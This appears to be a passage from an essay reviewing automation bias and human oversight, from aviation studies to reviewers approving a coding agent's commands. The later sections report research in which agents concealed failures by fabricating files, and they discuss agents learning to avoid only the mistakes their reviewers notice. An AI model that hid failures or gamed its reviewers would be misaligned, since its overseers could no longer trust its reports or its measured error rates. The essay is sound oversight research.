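Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, some for agent developers and some for the organizations that use agents. In one, reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, and writing down their own view first guards against that. It also leaves a record that others can examine. Nobody could do this for every step of a 60-step job, so it suits a few consequential decisions, such as whether to change how a database stores orders.

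Batch review deals with the opposite problem, too many small decisions. The agent finishes a coherent piece of work and then shows all the changes together, instead of asking permission for each. The reviewer can judge how the changes fit together, which is hard when they appear one at a time. But by then the agent has already acted, so batch review is safe only for reversible actions. It must be combined with another item on the list, firm limits on what the agent may do without approval.

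A third remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An employer can respond to missed errors by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. However, small samples make the results imprecise. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a month, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 percent. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Still, unlike most of the other remedies, it measures whether oversight is working.

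Regular practice without AI is the remedy closest to that of Bainbridge, who wanted operators to have some hands-on control in every shift. Reviewers would do the underlying task themselves often enough to stay good at it, so that someone in the organization always understands the work. This practice would use some of the time the agent saved. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to prevent people from approving work when they benefit from the approval, and to drop output targets that penalize careful checking.

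Wiener's point about timing is a problem for another of their proposals, that the system should show the reviewer questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Such a question could have led the engineer to look at step 14 on Tuesday, but on Friday evening it would have been one more thing to read while the shop was down. A pause before an irreversible action may be worthwhile even in an emergency, but most of these interruptions should come during quiet periods.

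Many of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and a few are original to the paper. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the remedies out.

### Whether better tools are enough

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that these problems call for better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, since batch review is itself a tool. But an explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, and they argue that long use of agents weakens that ability. People seldom study every explanation, and a wrong one can make a bad answer more convincing. An interface also can't do much about an employer who schedules eight hours of approvals in a row or assigns a reviewer without the expertise to judge the work.

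Their point about explanations counts against some of their own remedies, because a reviewer can also click through an on-screen question without thinking. Their point about employers is stronger, and military evidence supports it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The two work in much the same way, and either can fire without human input, but the services use them differently.

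Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said the Army's training favored rote drills over judgment. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of these incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the target, and the person confirmed a wrong one. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft and warns them that parts of AEGIS may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

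The comparison shows that an organization can strongly shape how people use similar machines. It can't show which policy is safer, because there were few accidents and their circumstances were very different. The Vincennes case also suggests that teaching people to be skeptical may not solve the problem, since that crew would have done better to trust the machine.

Kahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in the design of airliners. Airbus's computers prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits, while Boeing's warn the pilot but can be overridden. Both approaches have good safety records when the manufacturer applies them consistently. Boeing then added software to the 737 Max that could move the controls by itself, and did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software met two of Woods and Sarter's conditions for an automation surprise, because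 it acted unprompted and pilots did not fully understand it.

### Who gets the credit

Some recent papers use Wiener's terms without naming him. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, studied what designers of apps and websites were writing about AI in articles and on Reddit. Their background section includes "automation surprises" and "clumsy automation" in a list of "several of the core ironies noted by Bainbridge", with no separate citation for either. "Clumsy automation" is Wiener's term, and his study of the 757 came out six years after Bainbridge's paper, but a reader would reasonably conclude that both ideas were hers.

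The meaning of "clumsy automation" has also shifted. Shukla and colleagues describe it as making easy tasks easier while leaving hard ones as hard as before, or harder. Wiener objected to when the work arrives, as with the late runway change, not to how hard it is. The difference matters to designers, who might simplify a hard task but reschedule a badly timed one.

The table lists what five works cite the original researchers for. Five works are too few to show how the whole field assigns credit.

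| Work | Wiener | Bainbridge | Sarter and Woods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellen and Horvitz | With Curry: whether computers should monitor pilots; aviation's long awareness of skill loss | Over-reliance, difficulty taking over, loss of physical and mental skills | None |
| Kahn and colleagues | None | None | Woods only, with Sidney Dekker: knowing when to trust and when to monitor |
| Shukla and colleagues | None | Skill loss and other "ironies", including the two terms above | Woods only, with other co-authors: machines do not simply replace human tasks |
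| Mitchell and colleagues | None | More capable automation leaves people less able to step in | None |
| Wang and colleagues | None | The better the system, the less prepared the person who takes over | Mode error; with Charles Billings, automation surprise |

Most of these citations are fair. Wang and colleagues reasonably cite Sarter and Woods for automation surprises, although Wiener's survey of 757 pilots had raised the subject earlier. Sellen and Horvitz, who misspell his name as "Weiner", are right that he and Curry raised the question of computers monitoring pilots. They slightly overstate the 1980 paper's support for their claim that aviation has known about skill loss for decades, since its evidence on that point was anecdotal. Kahn and colleagues make Bainbridge's argument about lost practice in their discussion of Air France 447 and call the result ironic, but do not cite her.

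The term "automation surprise" has also broadened. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, use it for cases in which a system behaves differently from what workers expect, which would include a chatbot inventing a court ruling. A clearer display of the machine's settings could have helped Sarter and Woods's pilots, but it would not help a lawyer whose chatbot made up a citation.

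## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

Both sides accept that someone watching a machine that usually works will often miss its failures. They disagree about how much the machine's reliability causes these misses, whether poor monitoring makes the whole system less safe, and whether findings from cockpits apply to AI.

### Whether reliability makes people monitor worse

Wiener and Curry guessed in 1980 that moderately reliable equipment would catch people off guard more often than very unreliable or very reliable equipment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the experiments most directly relevant to this. They had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer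 monitored the gauges and corrected faults. When the computer missed a fault, the participant had to notice it and press a key.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already reported results from 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer always caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) for some participants and nine (56 percent) for others, and for the rest it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. All participants knew that the computer was not completely reliable. Those whose computer switched rates were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those with a constant rate caught far fewer. When the experimenters turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-rate group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

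So consistency mattered, but the level of reliability made no significant difference. This counts modestly against the 1980 conjecture, because Wiener and Curry expected people to stay alert when equipment often fails, and a computer that misses nearly half the faults fails often. But with only 24 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also didn't test equipment nearly as dependable as the kind that worried Wiener in 1985. The team took its hypothesis from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and did not set out to test Wiener and Curry's conjecture. On complacency, it cited a 1981 paper in whose title Wiener asked whether the term was useful for air safety.

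People who cite the 1993 paper for the hopeless-monitor view should take another of its results more seriously. When watching the gauges was the participants' only job, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. This suggests that they had missed failures because other tasks competed for their attention, which a designer or an employer can change. It is weaker evidence about waiting for a failure that comes once a year, because these participants had several to find in every session. Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) found that ten minutes of manual control partway through also improved detection afterward.

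In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied a different problem, which was how people act when a computer advises them. Skitka gave the figures in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each handled 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, over eight short simulated flights. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It was right about 88 events, silent about six and wrong about six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate.

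The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, and only one followed none. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

This is strong evidence of automation bias, since the right answer was on the screen the whole time. But Skitka and colleagues compared having an aid with not having one, rather than a good aid with a better one, so the experiment can't show that improving an aid makes its users perform worse. Later writers have also overstated the result. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, credit Skitka and colleagues with finding error rates of 55 percent and nearly 100 percent, but the averages in the NASA report work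 out to 41 and 65 percent.

Skitka also tested remedies on another 144 students. It did not help to add a second crew member, display the word "Verify" with each recommendation, or tell students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong recommendations students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second crew member was busy with multiplication problems, so this part of the study was not a fair test of the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a face match. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that experts are also susceptible to automation bias, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

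### People checking a coding agent

Much less research exists on people checking modern AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and described work on automation bias in AI-driven workplaces as limited. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gave an earlier figure of 93 percent.

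These approval rates don't by themselves prove that nobody is checking, though people often quote them as proof. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent. Anthropic thinks most of the requests were for safe, routine commands. Users also reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax, a site for software developers, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

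A better measure is how often people stop dangerous commands. Anthropic tested this, and Hyrax reported the results. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while a classifier, a program that screens each command automatically, stopped 937 (89 percent). People blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

That decline clearly measures approval fatigue. But people let through about five of every six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the main reason they did badly. Perhaps they didn't recognize the danger, or the request didn't make it plain. The decline also occurred within a session, which suggests that repetition caused it more than the agent's reliability did. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default reviewer for many of its subscribers,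 so it had a commercial interest in the result.

### Whether a worse supervisor makes a less safe system

Even if better machines make people worse at supervising them, the machine and supervisor together don't necessarily become less safe, as a hypothetical example shows.

| System | Errors in 10,000 actions | Errors the supervisor catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20 | 8 (40 percent) | 12 |
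| Better | 2 | 0.2 on average (10 percent) | 1.8 on average |

The supervisor of the better system is a quarter as likely to catch an error, but only 1.8 errors get through, compared with 12 for the worse system. Even if the supervisor caught none, only two would get through. The better system is therefore safer unless each of its remaining errors does more than about 6.7 times as much harm. In Law 19, Wiener raised the possibility that digital devices trade small errors for large ones, but he found no such difference in his own simulator comparison.

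Twelve errors also get through again if the better system's owner gives it 6.7 times as many actions to perform. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses this argument against the claim that token oversight is acceptable once AI makes fewer errors than people. Naito argues that where a single failure can do severe harm, what matters is the absolute number of failures, which rises if the number of actions grows faster than the error rate falls.

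The example also depends on the first supervisor being mediocre. If that supervisor had caught 19 of the 20 errors, only one would have remained, and the better system would have been less safe. Anyone replacing a well-supervised system therefore needs to know how many errors the supervisor was catching, which few organizations measure.

Skitka's experiment measured this trade-off. Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was right, but about two fewer where it was silent and four fewer where it was wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented, a much lower threshold than in the invented example. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nonetheless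 treated Skitka's result as grounds for "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found a similar trade-off in a simulated air traffic control task, where people with an aid were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

Anthropic replaced the tired reviewer with a classifier. This looks like a clear improvement on these numbers, though the classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm is broken also applies to it. Naito adds that where a person remains accountable, approving work because an unchecked program passed it means certifying something nobody has reviewed.

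Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which cockpits became more automated. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that poor monitoring cancels out the benefits of automation. But engines, crew training and air traffic control improved over the same period, so the safety record doesn't show how much of the gain came from cockpit computers. It also can't show that pilots were unnecessary, because accident statistics leave out the failures they caught. Nor is it direct evidence about law 19, since the kind of error that causes accidents could have changed even as the number of accidents fell.

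### What people contribute

Researchers also disagree about who deserves the credit for aviation's safety record. Skitka wrote that airplanes fly safely because automated aids are generally accurate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, give much more of the credit to people. They argue that their field has treated workers as unreliable machine parts ever since Paul Fitts, one of its founders, compared the fallibility of humans and machines in 1951. Its usual remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) all try to reduce the variation in what people do. Hollnagel and Dekker think this is backward, because real work never matches what designers imagined and people have to adapt to make it succeed.

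Their best example comes from heart surgery, where Richard Cook and David Woods watched anesthesia teams use new monitoring equipment. The standard display did not let the teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so they devised an elaborate set-up routine and repeated it before every operation. The teams came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen. In a study that counted departures from the designers' instructions, this routine would have been scored as a failure to comply.

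Hollnagel and Dekker report no new experiment, and nothing in their argument contradicts the finding that people miss failures. Their argument does expose a bias in how researchers measure supervision. Parasuraman and Skitka fixed the right answer to every event in advance, so participants could be marked down for missing something but not credited for improvising. A supervisor who catches 10 percent of a machine's errors may still be useful in other ways, for instance by noticing that the machine is doing the wrong job. Nobody has measured that for AI agents. Hollnagel and Dekker's paper extends Bainbridge's idea of irony and cites Sarter and Woods, but not Earl Wiener. The Wiener in its references is Norbert, the mathematician who founded cybernetics.

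### Whether cockpit findings apply to AI

The case for applying them is that people have not changed, even though the machines have. The laboratory evidence supports this better than the accident reports do, because Parasuraman's and Skitka's participants were ordinary adults and students at desktop computers, so they didn't miss failures because of something peculiar to airline pilots. Qadir and Mumtaz argue that the ironies of automation persist with generative AI, but their data, about 105,000 YouTube comments, can't show whether people monitor it badly.

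Critics point out that, unlike most AI users, pilots are carefully selected and trained for years. This is a reason to expect AI users to do worse, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that expertise is no protection anyway. The difference does matter when people cite aviation's safety record to reassure others about AI, because airlines achieved that record with two trained pilots, compulsory simulator sessions and independent accident investigators. A company gets none of these when it buys a coding agent.

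A better objection is that cockpit automation follows fixed rules. The Boeing 737-300 that Sarter and Woods studied had a finite list of modes, and a pilot surprised by one could look up the rule and expect the same behavior next time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do. The research on mode errors therefore applies only partly to AI agents. Users can misunderstand an agent's settings, such as which files it may change, but learning every setting would still not tell them what it will do.

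Agents can also mislead people in ways that cockpit instruments seldom do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for instance by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. Skitka's students could always check the aid against accurate gauges, but a person who reads only an agent's summary has no such check. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how well people will oversee agents.

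The volume of output also makes the work different. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns people who have almost nothing to look at, but someone overseeing an agent has too much. By Naito's arithmetic, reviewers can keep up only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the time they have. If that workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. As some evidence of what overload does, Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

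Naito limits the argument to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A company running its own agents can give them less to do if it will accept less output. For such a company, Parasuraman's finding about competing tasks is probably a better guide than the vigilance research, because an engineer who supervises an agent usually has other work to do at the same time.

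### Whether users will adapt

Some people expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users only have to judge the results a search engine returns, but they must authorize an agent's actions while a long plan is under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that some improvements make oversight harder, citing a finding that training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools that don't exist.

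Anthropic's data on experienced users support the optimists' view. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that these users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes AI research, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40 percent. The site also reports that interruptions rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Interruptions should have fallen if people had merely become complacent.

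This pattern counts against the claim that oversight always degrades the overseer. But nobody reported whether the interruptions caught mistakes, and experienced users may simply have been giving the agent harder tasks. People who found the agent difficult to supervise may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look better. The pattern also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's later test, because users could learn over months which moments need their attention and still grow careless by the fiftieth request of an afternoon.

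### Whether better-aligned systems will need less oversight

Another objection is that oversight will matter less as developers get better at alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now. They add that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them.

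These replies rebut the claim that oversight will become unnecessary, but not the weaker claim that it can be reduced. In the invented example, the better system is safer even though it still makes errors and its supervisor is nearly useless, so this result doesn't require perfect alignment.

Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger argument about how developers would know that alignment had improved. If training rewards careless approvals, an agent may learn which mistakes its reviewers notice and avoid only those. Its recorded errors might then fall from 20 to two while its real errors fell much less, and the calculation that made the better system look safer would use the wrong number. Mitchell and colleagues would accept users' approvals as a training signal only if someone audited them against an independent measure of oversight quality. That audit needs a human or machine reviewer who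 can find errors the other reviewers missed.
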